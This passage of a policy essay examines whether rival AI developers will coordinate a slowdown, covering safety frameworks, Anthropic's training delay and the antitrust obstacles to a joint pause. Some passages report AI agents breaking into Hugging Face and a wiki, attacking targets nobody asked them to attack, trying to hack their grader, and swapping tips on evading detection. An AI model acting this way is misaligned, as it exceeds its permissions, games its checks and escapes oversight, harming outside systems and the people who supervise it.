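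VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that the US administration asked AI companies to pause work on the mathematics behind encryption after Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told officials they were making much faster progress on it than expected. Private talks had been going on since the summer. The companies had not broken encryption outright, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. This alarmed the National Security Agency (NSA), the government's codebreaking agency, partly because China might steal the work. It is unclear whether all the companies paused.

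Anthropic and OpenAI did not announce a pause in their joint statement, though they may have paused quietly. They cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries, and added that "American labs are not the only research labs". They have a point, since a developer that stops testing its models for this ability might release one that has it. But their argument is the usual one against slowing down unilaterally, and they made it about a narrow field of research where the danger was unusually clear and the government wanted a pause.

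### Danger, public pressure or government demand?

Danger, public alarm and government interest all increased between 2023 and 2026, so their effects are hard to separate, though the order of events helps a little.

| When | What the companies did | What came shortly before | A government's part in it |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Founded the Frontier Model Forum | A White House meeting on safeguards | It had asked for voluntary safeguards |
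| May 2024 | Made the Seoul commitments | Months of talks before the summit | South Korea and Britain hosted |
| March 2025 | Agreed to share information | A year of legal work | None is apparent |
| August 2025 | Published tests of each other's models | No obvious crisis | None is apparent |
| By September 2026 | Began talks on a standards body | Models had broken into outside systems, and Washington had restricted or delayed others | The White House told them to agree on standards first |
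| September 2026 | Signed the White House accord | Resignations and calls for a slowdown | The White House hosted |
| November 2026 | Signed the Paris Call | The same public alarm | France hosted |
| December 2026 | Made the cryptography statement | Their own discoveries | It helped decide what they disclosed |

The talks on a standards body followed a summer in which several developers' models broke into other organisations' systems during tests. This fits the convergence hypothesis, which predicts that rivals will start talking soon after visible accidents. If the talks had been going on for several weeks by 15 September, they began before the resignations and Amodei's essay made AI safety front-page news that month, so public pressure alone can't explain them.

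Government pressure was also increasing that summer. Axios reported that the US government twice restricted or delayed access to new models, first Anthropic's and then OpenAI's. According to VandeHei, the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows, and the administration has rejected or pulled back several. Developers that face unpredictable interventions have a good reason to want agreed standards, even if they don't fear their own technology. It is also unclear whether the companies' talks began before or after the White House told them to reach an agreement.

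Officials reacted to the same accidents and discoveries as the companies did, so danger may have encouraged cooperation mainly by alarming governments. The cryptography case is the clearest exception, since the companies knew about the weaknesses first and reported them to the government. Even there, the government then pressed for the more demanding step.

Governments were least involved in two of the steps, the information-sharing agreement and the mutual tests. Both date from 2025, when models were much less dangerous than a year later. If fear of the technology were the main reason developers cooperate, their unprompted cooperation should have become more ambitious in 2026. The standards body might become an example, but its founders would have to give it the power to delay their own models.

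## Have AI rivals held back for the sake of safety?

Developers can share warnings and write standards without slowing down, so a harder test of the convergence hypothesis is whether any of them has delayed building or releasing something. By December 2026 one developer, Anthropic, had postponed training its next model and paused some releases to work on safety. But it acted alone, and no rival is publicly known to have postponed a training run in response.

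### Promises with an escape clause

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic each publish a safety framework, which sets out the safeguards a model needs before the company develops it further or releases it. All three have at some point made their caution depend on their rivals'.

In April 2025 OpenAI said it might adjust its safety requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that it would not add much to the overall risk. In February 2025 Google DeepMind had written that its safeguards would protect society only if other developers adopted similar ones, and that its own adoption might depend on whether they did.

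Anthropic started with the strictest promise, made in 2023, to stop training more capable models if its safety measures fell behind. It later reserved the right to lower its safeguards if a rival was about to reach the same dangerous capability without equivalent protection. From February 2026 it no longer promised to stop regardless of what its rivals did. Its new policy was to delay development if it believed both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

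These conditions follow the logic of a stag hunt. They may encourage caution, since a company has a reason to be careful if it knows that its own recklessness will free everyone else to be reckless. But they also let one careless developer release the others from their promises. OpenAI's clause allows the company to match a more reckless rival but doesn't commit it to match a more cautious one.

### The summer of 2026

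In June 2026 Anthropic called for a coordinated pause that all the participants could verify. The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI* pointed out that there was no way to confirm that rivals had stopped, no agreed threshold for going too fast, and nobody with the standing to call a pause. Some critics suspected a business strategy. In Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself*, Mark Riedl, a computing professor at Georgia Tech, complained that the big AI companies were all jumping on the recursive self-improvement "hype train".

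The following month, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Senior signatories included Amodei, Pachocki, Meta AI chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and Google DeepMind chief strategy officer Jasjeet Sekhon.

The signatories wanted the option of slowing down later, a much smaller request than slowing down now. They said each company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Leo Gao of OpenAI added in a personal comment that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". John Schulman, chief scientist of the start-up Thinking Machines, said he wanted the companies to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved.

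These people gave up very little by signing, but it may still have been useful. In a stag hunt, each side needs to know that the other would prefer mutual restraint, and Schulman said he had signed partly to establish that common knowledge. Senior scientists at four rival companies now knew that their counterparts shared their worries.

Also in July, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, had broken into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026) describes an earlier episode that OpenAI had kept quiet about. Its agents had taken over a German programming wiki, made more than 15,000 edits and used it as a message board to swap tips on evading restrictions and detection. It is unclear whether OpenAI privately warned the other members of the Frontier Model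 Forum.

### Amodei's first essay

On 12 September, Amodei (2026) called in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for the industry to slow down. One of his reasons was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the start of the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. The other was the Hugging Face incident. In the same week, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives.

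Amodei was alarmed by how the agents behaved as a group during the incident. They attacked targets that were unrelated to their task and that nobody had asked them to attack. Some sacrificed themselves so that the group could succeed, and they tried to hack the system grading them. The damage was small, but Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar tendencies could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He urged every frontier developer to act as if the incident had happened to it.

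One company's accident helped persuade the head of a rival company to argue for slowing down, and two months later that rival delayed a model. This is some evidence against Tan's prediction that accidents short of catastrophe will not slow the race.

Amodei proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier developer would take in embedded evaluators, outside safety assessors with continuing, employee-like access.
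2. Developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law made this difficult.
3. Democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed to the first step immediately. This was a real concession because the evaluators could publish their findings without Anthropic's editorial control, but it did not require the company to slow development. The limits on speed were in the second step, which depended on the other companies.

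Amodei also said he had not supported a pause in 2023 because models were then too weak to deceive people or carry out cyberattacks, so researchers could have learned little about those dangers from studying them. He thought current models showed enough worrying behaviour to study, and that an extra year or two of this work could greatly reduce the risk. This argument gives developers a respectable reason for not having supported a slowdown sooner. If he is right, a slowdown also becomes more valuable as AI gets more dangerous, which favours the convergence hypothesis.

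### "Free to slow down"

Parekh (2026) reports in *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* that Altman, Musk, Hassabis and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, all agreed within hours. Nvidia's Jensen Huang did not. His company sells the chips developers use to race one another, so a slowdown might reduce its sales without giving it the safer competition that the developers would gain.

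President Trump rejected the idea, and Parekh recalls that Washington called it a hoax. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who has advised Trump on AI, answered that the companies were free to slow down.

Sacks had a point, since no law requires a developer to train its next model as soon as it can, and a company that thinks its work could cause a catastrophe has a reason to stop whether or not its competitors do. But the companies were asking for a rule that would bind all of them. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player is free to hold back but does worse by doing so. Sacks's answer would be more persuasive if one company's restraint made everyone much safer, as in the harmony game.

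Agreeing with Amodei in public required little sacrifice. The endorsements carried some legal risk, as a later antitrust lawsuit showed, but that risk came from appearing to cooperate and would have been the same if nobody had slowed down.

### What Anthropic gave up

On 30 November, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed five principles for a law on frontier AI. Developers would have to assess the risks of a frontier model when they started training it or using it internally. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models and could block them. Every frontier developer would have embedded evaluators. Developers would have to wait before using a much more capable model to build the next one. Finally, a developer whose model crossed a capability threshold without matching improvements in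 safety could not go on training or deploying it.

*Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Amodei also considered limiting the computing power available for AI research, but preferred blocking unsafe models because developers could then move faster by making their technology safer.

Amodei also announced measures that Anthropic was taking without waiting for a law. These affected different stages of the company's work, though news reports sometimes treated them as a single pause.

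| What Anthropic changed | What it did | What this cost |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Moved pretraining, the first major stage of building a model, from November to January or later | At least six weeks |
| Public release | Paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better classifiers, which screen for misuse | Revenue from the launches that slipped |
| Internal release | Limited employees' use of one frontier model while it tested the model and strengthened its monitoring | Some help with its own work |
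| AI research | Barred each model that advances the frontier from research on more capable models for 14 days after training | Two weeks' use of its best research tool |
| Staff | Moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work, and began moving more than 100 others | Some of its best people for building models |

These measures are a bigger sacrifice than anything the developers had done together. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that six weeks is "very substantial" when American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If the leader is three months ahead, a six-week delay gives up nearly half its lead. The transfers may matter as much as the delay. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they include several of Anthropic's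 most senior leaders in capability research.

A six-week delay is still small compared with how much AI has sped up Anthropic's research. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. At double speed, a year's worth of progress takes 26 weeks, or 32 with a six-week delay.

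The 14-day wait is probably the smallest sacrifice. Amodei recommended a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days for the industry, roughly four to six times as long as the one Anthropic adopted. As an invented example, suppose a developer trains a better model every 90 days, and each new model makes its research 20% faster than the last one did. If the developer waits 14 days before using the new model for research, it loses about 3% of the progress it would have made in those 90 days. It would lose 11% with a 60-day wait and 17% with a 90-day wait.

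Safety researchers can use the new model during the wait, which gives them a short head start. A longer wait might extend that head start and also make pacing easier to sustain, as Fudenberg and Koh's theory predicts when safety research moves faster relative to capability. Amodei has said the wait may get longer, but Parekh notes that Amodei describes these voluntary steps as experiments, not permanent commitments.

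Investors did not seem to regard the delay as a sacrifice. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% when the market opened that day. Investors may have thought that a better reputation was worth more than releasing the model six weeks earlier, or that six weeks would make no difference. One day's trading in a newly listed company is weak evidence either way, particularly as the shares had dipped below their initial price of $83 the week before. But if investors reward restraint, slowing down costs developers less than they usually claim, which weakens their main excuse for not doing it.

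### Why did Anthropic do it?

Amodei said Anthropic had delayed training to give itself time to protect the next model from theft and improve its alignment, not because of a safety or security incident at the company. He said Anthropic would wait longer if it wasn't satisfied by January. The extra staff had already helped find and fix more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. A company only pretending to slow down would not need to do this work, though better security also protects Anthropic's business.

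Other pressures pushed in the same direction. Nolan says more than 100 people protested outside Anthropic's headquarters on the day its shares began trading. A few days earlier, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, had declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab. The government was also intervening over unreleased models. The cryptographic weaknesses that Anthropic disclosed five days after the essay would have been another strong reason to be careful about releasing the models that found them.

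The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, judges that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing to its own short-term disadvantage, and sometimes doesn't. At other times, he adds, circumstances force its decisions in ways that aren't obvious. Outsiders can't rule out that circumstances forced the release pause, but this is a less likely explanation for moving senior researchers to safety work indefinitely.

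Amodei's own explanation is the "race to the top", in which one company adopts a responsible practice and competition pushes the others to copy it. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic. He says that after a few recruits do this, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz likes the idea but worries that candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic may exaggerate how much the practice mattered.

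This would be a different route to the outcome the convergence hypothesis predicts, since companies would become more careful by competing for staff and customers, without any agreement. It should work best for practices that require little sacrifice. A rival might publish an extra safety report to attract a good researcher, but it is much less likely to give up six weeks of its lead. Amodei admits that a company does most to raise other companies' standards when it leads the field, and that leading also speeds up the race. Mowshowitz thinks the higher standards don't justify a faster race if even Anthropic's best practices are far from adequate.

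### Did anyone follow?

On 23 November, a week before Amodei's second essay, Pachocki proposed industry-wide limits on AI development. According to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Urges Industry Limits on AI Development* (2026), the limits could depend partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. A model with a perplexity of 4 is on average as uncertain as someone choosing between four equally likely options, so a lower figure means better predictions.

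A shared measure would let developers agree on a limit and see whether they had passed it. But two models with the same perplexity could differ greatly in how dangerous they were. Altman called the proposal the most important thing OpenAI had published in a while, and Parekh notes that Amodei credited OpenAI for the measure. OpenAI and Anthropic were at least starting to discuss the same kind of limit.

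Their conduct since 12 September is more varied than their words.

| Developer | What its leaders said | What it is known to have done |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Amodei called for pacing and then for a law | Delayed training and releases, moved staff to safety work, and sold shares to the public |
| OpenAI | Altman agreed, and Pachocki proposed common limits | Launched more autonomous products on 29 September, and adopted safety requirements that could slow later releases |
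| Google DeepMind | Hassabis agreed | Credited AI's improvement of itself for a leap in its Gemini models |
| xAI | Musk agreed | Nothing comparable to Anthropic's delay |

Google DeepMind's remark came one day before Amodei's second essay, according to Constantin. Anthropic doesn't contrast clearly with Google DeepMind, since a few weeks earlier it had said that AI was speeding up its own research enough to meet its threshold for a dramatic acceleration. There is also no sign that any of these companies has cut its spending on computing power. Anthropic's record-breaking stock market debut will make it easier to pay for larger models once the delay is over.

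OpenAI may have slowed down more than it has announced. For *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies. They said both companies had unreleased models that were far more powerful than their public ones and difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. They also said many employees no longer believed these models could be released safely. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company's new safety requirements could slow releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back "even when it costs us", and mentioned the training delay that Amodei described the following week.

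Both companies were withholding their strongest models, but there is no evidence that either did so because the other did. A developer that can't control a model has plenty of selfish reasons to keep it from customers, including lawsuits and the risk that it will attack someone. Their caution supports the convergence hypothesis's claim that visible danger changes behaviour, but it is much weaker evidence about whether the companies will cooperate.

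Withholding a model from the public may not slow the race either. Some employees proposed keeping the best models inside the companies, where the models could still help design their successors. A developer that did this would lose revenue but might not slow down, and its rivals would find it harder to see how far ahead it was. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, such secrecy makes pacing harder to sustain. Anthropic's spokesperson acknowledged that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

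### Early convergence, cheap talk or a leader's tactics?

An optimist can point out that events have followed roughly the order Sutskever predicted. AI began to feel powerful, frightening incidents followed, and within months the heads of fiercely competing companies had endorsed a slowdown and one company had begun its own. Large changes in an industry usually start with one firm, and six weeks is little time for others to change their training plans.

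A sceptic would say that nearly everything on this list is talk. In September four chief executives endorsed Amodei's call for a slowdown, but by December only his company had announced a delay to its training. The proposals also tend to put off the main sacrifices until a government acts, which lets everyone keep racing in the meantime. For most of the industry, this reading fits the public evidence best. It fits Anthropic less well, because transferring more than 100 people and postponing a flagship model are real sacrifices even if the share price went up.

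Dave Karpf, who studies technology and politics at George Washington University, thinks the leading company is protecting its lead. A company that is ahead gains if everyone slows down together, because its rivals lose time they might have used to catch up. In June, Willison (2026) quoted a related argument from Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher who wants wider access to powerful models. Howard argued that if the leading lab really wanted to slow recursive self-improvement, it could agree not to use its best model for frontier research and let everyone else use it, but that Anthropic was doing the opposite.

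Howard thought the frontier would then stand still by definition, but a runner-up with access to the best model could use it to overtake the leader. Howard did, however, identify what a self-interested leader would refuse to do. Anthropic's 14-day wait is a small step towards meeting Howard's test, but its release pause has the opposite effect, because its own staff can use, with some limits, models that outsiders can't.

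The training delay is hard to explain as a tactic to protect Anthropic's lead. A company with that aim would press for a slowdown that bound everyone and keep going at full speed until it got one, but Anthropic gave up part of its lead first. However, Roussel and colleagues found in their model that a frightened leader can also pause more easily than anyone else, and Anthropic's February policy made a delay depend on its being ahead. A company worried about safety and one worried about its lead may therefore behave the same way until a rival catches up.

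The readings do predict different things from now on.

| What to watch | Early convergence | Cheap talk | A leader protecting its lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's decision in January | It waits longer if its safeguards aren't ready, even if a rival has overtaken it | It starts training on schedule, ready or not | It waits only while it is still ahead |
| Rivals' training plans | At least one other developer delays a model | Nobody else delays | Rivals delay only if a law makes them |
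| The 14-day wait | It grows towards 60 days, and others copy it | It stays short or quietly disappears | Anthropic wants a longer wait for everyone but won't adopt one alone |
| Use of the best models | Developers limit their own research use as well as public access | Nothing changes | The leader restricts outsiders and keeps using the models itself |

The most informative case would be a rival releasing a clearly better model before January while Anthropic's safeguards were still not good enough. Anthropic would then lose customers as well as time by waiting, and waiting could no longer protect a lead.

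## May AI developers lawfully agree to slow down?

A firm promise among rival developers to develop AI more slowly would probably be illegal in the United States today, and the ambitious version of the convergence hypothesis requires such a promise. Anthropic broke no antitrust law by delaying its next model on its own. If it had first obtained a promise from OpenAI or Google to do the same, every company in the agreement might have broken the law. Developers can also legally lobby together for a law that slows everyone down.

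### Buist v. Anthropic

Courts may soon have to consider the question. On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's first essay, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, in the Northern District of California. They accuse the companies of agreeing to slow the improvement of competing products, in breach of section 1 of the Sherman Act. Huamani reports that the plaintiffs want to represent everyone in the country who pays for these services. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that they are seeking a jury trial, an injunction and damages of three times what subscribers lost.

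The plaintiffs built their case from press reports and the executives' public statements, without leaked emails or secret witnesses. They argue that the companies' agreement was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public", treating Amodei's essay as the offer and his rivals' replies as acceptance. They also cite Chris Lehane's confirmation that OpenAI was already working with Anthropic and Google on safety.

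Amodei wrote that the government would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an antitrust exemption to start work. The plaintiffs argue that asking for a waiver shows the companies knew they were coordinating, and that going ahead without one shows intent.

The first half of this argument is weak. Careful companies ask about the law when they are unsure of it, and they would stop asking if courts treated the question as an admission of guilt. The second half depends on what the companies went ahead with. Altman was writing about consistent safety requirements that would give the public confidence, and developers can discuss those without agreeing on how fast to develop AI.

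The alleged harm is that subscribers will pay for products that improve more slowly than they would under competition. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a slowdown makes a $20-a-month subscription worth 5% less for six months. Each subscriber loses $6, or $18 after a court triples it, so ten million subscribers could claim $180 million. But they would have to prove that the products would otherwise have been better, and they sued before a slowdown could have had much effect. An injunction is easier to justify because it requires only a threat of harm.

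The plaintiffs don't claim that the companies' safety concerns are fake. They accept that each company may slow down by itself, and that all of them may ask Congress for regulation or an exemption. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, even says that AI "could kill us all" if private agreements between companies control its safety.

The four companies did not immediately respond to the Associated Press's request for comment. As of early December, no formal answer from them or ruling on the claims is widely known, so the theory remains untested.

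### When does talk become an agreement?

Section 1 covers only agreements. Rivals often behave alike without making one, as when a petrol station matches the price across the road. Lawyers call this parallel conduct, and it is legal even if each firm is watching the other. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court required plaintiffs to allege facts that make an agreement plausible. Parallel conduct that the firms could just as easily have chosen independently is not enough. Four chief executives who say that a slowdown would be good may share that opinion without having agreed to slow down.

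However, an agreement doesn't have to be written or secret. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), the manager of a cinema chain sent eight film distributors a letter that named all eight as recipients and asked them to make competing cinemas charge higher prices. There was no proof that the distributors had spoken to one another, but the Supreme Court held that they had conspired because each knew the plan involved the others and took part in it.

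This precedent helps the plaintiffs, since Amodei also proposed a joint plan that all his rivals could read. But the distributors then did much of what the letter asked, whereas only one of the four AI companies, Anthropic, has announced a delay to training. It did so more than two months after the lawsuit began. Its rivals' failure to follow is evidence against the convergence hypothesis, but it helps their legal defense.

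A public proposal can be risky even if nobody accepts it. In 2004 the head of Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupons, told investors on a call how his company would end a price war with its only major rival. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) treated this as an invitation to collude, and Valassis settled in 2006. The FTC relied on a different law that private plaintiffs can't use, so the case doesn't help the subscribers directly.

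Under the *Noerr-Pennington* doctrine, competitors may jointly ask the government for laws, even laws that would hurt their rivals. This should protect the employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier*, because they were asking for government action. But the doctrine does not protect a private deal that companies make while they wait for the law.

Encouragement from officials does not amount to legal permission either. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), oil companies argued that officials had known about and approved their scheme to support petrol prices. The Supreme Court held that this approval gave them no immunity, because they had not followed the procedure Congress had set for obtaining it. The White House has told three AI developers to agree on safety standards, but this would give them little protection if they also agreed on how fast to develop AI.

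### Would safety justify it?

If a court found that developers had made an agreement, it would then decide whether the agreement was illegal per se or should be weighed under the rule of reason. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) examines a scheme by the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. Under the scheme, developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails, its developer pauses and notifies the others, which stop work on similar models. They all resume once they have dealt with the danger and met agreed safety thresholds.

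The legal risk depends on how firmly the developers commit themselves:

- If each developer decides for itself whether to pause, there is no agreement and little legal risk.
- If each signs a separate contract with the same auditor, which runs the tests and triggers the pauses, the scheme is easier to defend. But one company's failed test still stops another company's work.
- If the developers promise one another to pause, a court might see a plain restriction on output and condemn it per se. They would then have no chance to argue that the pause prevented a disaster.

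Felstead points out that commitments, notifications, checks and penalties for cheating make a pause effective but also prove that the companies have an agreement.

The rule of reason might not protect the developers either. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), a society of engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding, which stopped members from discussing fees until a client had provisionally chosen one of them. The society argued that engineers who competed on price would cut corners and produce dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this argument as "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman ...".

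Under the rule of reason, a court counts only benefits to competition in an agreement's favour. It doesn't ask whether the public would be safer with less competition, because Congress decided in favour of competition when it passed the Sherman Act. Developers that share a way of testing models can argue that it helps each of them make a better product. If they agree to slow down because the race itself is dangerous, they are making the same kind of argument that the Supreme Court rejected in National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States (1978), where engineers claimed that competitive bidding would endanger public safety.

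Two differences might help the AI companies. The engineers' ban covered simple projects as well as dangerous ones, whereas a pause could apply only to models that had failed a test. Felstead also suggests that a court might be more lenient because the risks from AI are catastrophic and fall mostly on people who never bought the product. This argument is less convincing, since people who cross a badly built bridge didn't hire the engineer either.

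A company's lawyers also have to consider the cost of being sued, even if they expect to win. A case could last for years and lead to further class actions, and state attorneys general can sue regardless of what federal officials think. These risks could discourage some cooperation that a court would have allowed.

### What carmakers did with joint technical work

People who fear collusion have good historical evidence. American carmakers began researching air pollution together in 1953, and in 1955 they agreed to share patents on pollution controls without charging royalties. In January 1969 the Justice Department accused General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association of using this cooperation to make sure none of them got ahead of the others.

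According to the department, the companies had agreed to fit new controls only on dates acceptable to all of them. In early 1964 they allegedly agreed to hold back exhaust controls in California until the 1967 models. That summer, California approved devices made by independent companies, and the carmakers then found that they could fit controls a year earlier, on their 1966 models. They settled in October 1969 through a consent decree, a court order that both sides accept without a trial. They did not admit wrongdoing, but they promised not to restrain one another's work on pollution controls.

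The European case is better established, because the companies admitted taking part. Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group met regularly to discuss a system that cleans diesel exhaust by injecting a liquid called AdBlue. A car with a larger AdBlue tank can remove more pollution between refills. From 2009 to 2014, the companies coordinated the size of these tanks and assured one another that they would not try to clean exhaust better than the law required.

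In July 2021 the European Commission fined BMW and Volkswagen a total of about €875 million. Daimler paid nothing because it had revealed the cartel. The Commission reduced the fines because it had never before punished a cartel solely for limiting technical development. It also told the carmakers that some of their joint work was lawful, including a standard filler neck for the tanks.

The companies in both cases admitted or were accused of holding back technology that protected the public, whereas an AI slowdown would hold back the technology that creates the danger. A critic could still object that outsiders can't easily tell the two kinds of agreement apart. Engineers who meet to discuss safety can also agree on how little safety is enough, and customers may not learn about it for years.

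One safeguard would be to allow agreements that set a minimum level of safety but not a maximum. The German carmakers set a maximum by agreeing, in effect, to do no better than the law required. A shared standard for testing AI models would leave each developer free to test more thoroughly, though once they had all met it, they might see little reason to spend more. A limit on capability would also be a maximum, but on what models can do rather than on their safety, and would need a separate justification.

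European regulators have accepted such a justification at least once. In 1999 the Commission allowed companies that made over 90% of Europe's washing machines to stop producing and importing the least efficient models. This reduced customers' choice, but the Commission estimated that the benefits to society were more than seven times the extra cost of better machines. EU law permits some restrictive agreements that bring improvements and give consumers a fair share of the benefit. AI developers would find it much harder to quantify the disasters a slowdown prevented.

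Companies can also face antitrust investigations for agreeing to be more careful. In 2019 the Justice Department investigated Ford, Honda, BMW and Volkswagen after they agreed with California to meet stricter emissions limits than the Trump administration wanted. It dropped the investigation early the next year. AI developers therefore have to worry about whether officials support their cause, as well as about the law.

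### Changing the law, or avoiding the need to

The developers' lawyers and critics have made several proposals, which differ mainly in whether they would permit a slowdown and whether they would protect companies from private lawsuits.

| Option | What it would make easier | Would it protect against a suit like Buist? | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | Nothing new, though much safety work is already lawful | No | An agreed slowdown would probably stay illegal |
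| Agency guidance | Sharing tests, warnings and standards | No, though it might influence a judge | A later administration can withdraw it |
| Business review letter | One arrangement that companies describe in advance | No, though it might help their defence | Officials are unlikely to approve a plan to produce less |
| Statutory exemption | Whatever Congress chose to permit, including a slowdown | Yes, if the companies kept to its terms | It could shelter ordinary collusion, and nobody would have to slow down |
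| Government-run voluntary agreement | Coordination on terms that officials had approved | Yes, as a defence in court | The government has to want it |
| Regulation | A slowdown without any agreement | Yes, for conduct the law required | Congress has to decide when AI is too dangerous |

The case for leaving the law alone is stronger than the developers' request for a waiver might suggest. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, the lawyer Evan Miller argues that developers already have more room for joint safety work than people assume. Altman's refusal to wait for an exemption also suggests this. But an article in ProMarket, a competition policy publication, warns that even an alliance in which AI companies share sensitive information to protect critical software could breach section 1.

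Clearer guidance would help with this kind of work. American companies used to rely on guidelines for collaborations among competitors that the two federal agencies published in 2000. These described "safety zones" in which the agencies would not normally object. One covered joint research if at least three other independent research efforts could compete with it. A consortium of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google might have had fewer than three equally capable rivals, which would have put it outside this zone. The zones also never protected agreements that were illegal per se.

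The agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024 without replacing them. Andrew Ferguson, then an FTC commissioner and now the agency's chairman, voted against the withdrawal. According to a submission from the Mercatus Center at George Mason University, the agencies asked the public on 23 February 2026 whether they should issue new guidelines. Felstead notes that several respondents asked the agencies to protect AI safety work. He would like new guidelines to explain when a court should judge a pause by the rule of reason. No replacement is known to have appeared by early December.

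Guidance was also the most popular option among the antitrust experts whom the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, consulted for *AI & Antitrust* (2026). Most thought it would be useful but opposed a formal exemption. Some wanted the agencies to reply quickly to requests for business review letters. One warned that companies have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another said that *Professional Engineers* arguably bars the agencies from trading off competition against safety at all. If that expert is right, guidance can clarify what is already legal but can't make an agreed slowdown legal.

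Amodei's word "waiver" is therefore misleading if it suggests that an official could excuse the companies. The agencies can promise not to sue, as they did in the pandemic letters, but only Congress can prevent subscribers or states from suing. An earlier article in Lawfare suggested that Congress could create safe harbours for safety work, or copy the exemption that lets companies share information about cyber threats. Copying that exemption would help developers warn one another about attacks, but it wouldn't cover a slowdown unless Congress broadened it.

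Congress has considered something similar. Gold (2026) reports in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators secured a narrow exemption for AI companies in the annual defence bill earlier in 2026. But by September the idea had powerful opponents, including Senator Josh Hawley, who said there was "no world" in which he would let the most powerful companies in history collaborate free of antitrust law.

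Ferguson was nearly as hostile. In Godoy (2026), *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, he says that companies asking for regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time set off "all of my alarm bells". He thinks new rules would keep challengers out while the exemption let the incumbents cooperate. He was giving a personal opinion and didn't name Anthropic. According to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, AI companies asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would permit a coordinated slowdown. That request goes well beyond the narrow waiver for conversations that Amodei described in September.

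*How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an exemption "a ruse" and argues for a different structure for safety talks until Washington provides real leadership. The suspicion is reasonable, but an exemption could include safeguards against abuse. It could apply only to limits triggered by a failed safety test, require officials to attend meetings, forbid any discussion of prices or customers, and expire after a year or two. Such an exemption would offer little to companies that wanted cover for a cartel, and would still leave every developer free to race.

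A government-run voluntary agreement, like the one for medical supplies under the Defense Production Act in 2020, would provide more supervision. But that agreement was meant to increase supply, so using one to restrain development is untested. Only the government can start one, and President Trump has rejected calls for a slowdown, which makes the near-term obstacle political rather than legal.

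If a law required developers to stop when a model crossed a dangerous threshold, they would not need to agree with each other, and they would be obeying the law rather than conspiring. Felstead considers this the cleanest solution, though in June he also thought it the least likely in the near term. One of the Chamber's experts preferred it because the major developers had already shown that they would not put safety first on their own. A law would also bind companies that would never have signed a voluntary agreement. Amodei proposed such a law in November, so developers that sincerely want a slowdown can seek it through legislation without asking for an exemption.

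Even if Congress exempted a private pact from American antitrust law, companies that also operate in Europe could still break EU competition law by joining it. The EU's competition chief doesn't seem eager to allow such a pact, judging by Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*. At the same event, a senior American official was more open-minded, and said enforcers needed to hear more about the proposed safety collaborations before deciding whether they were a problem.

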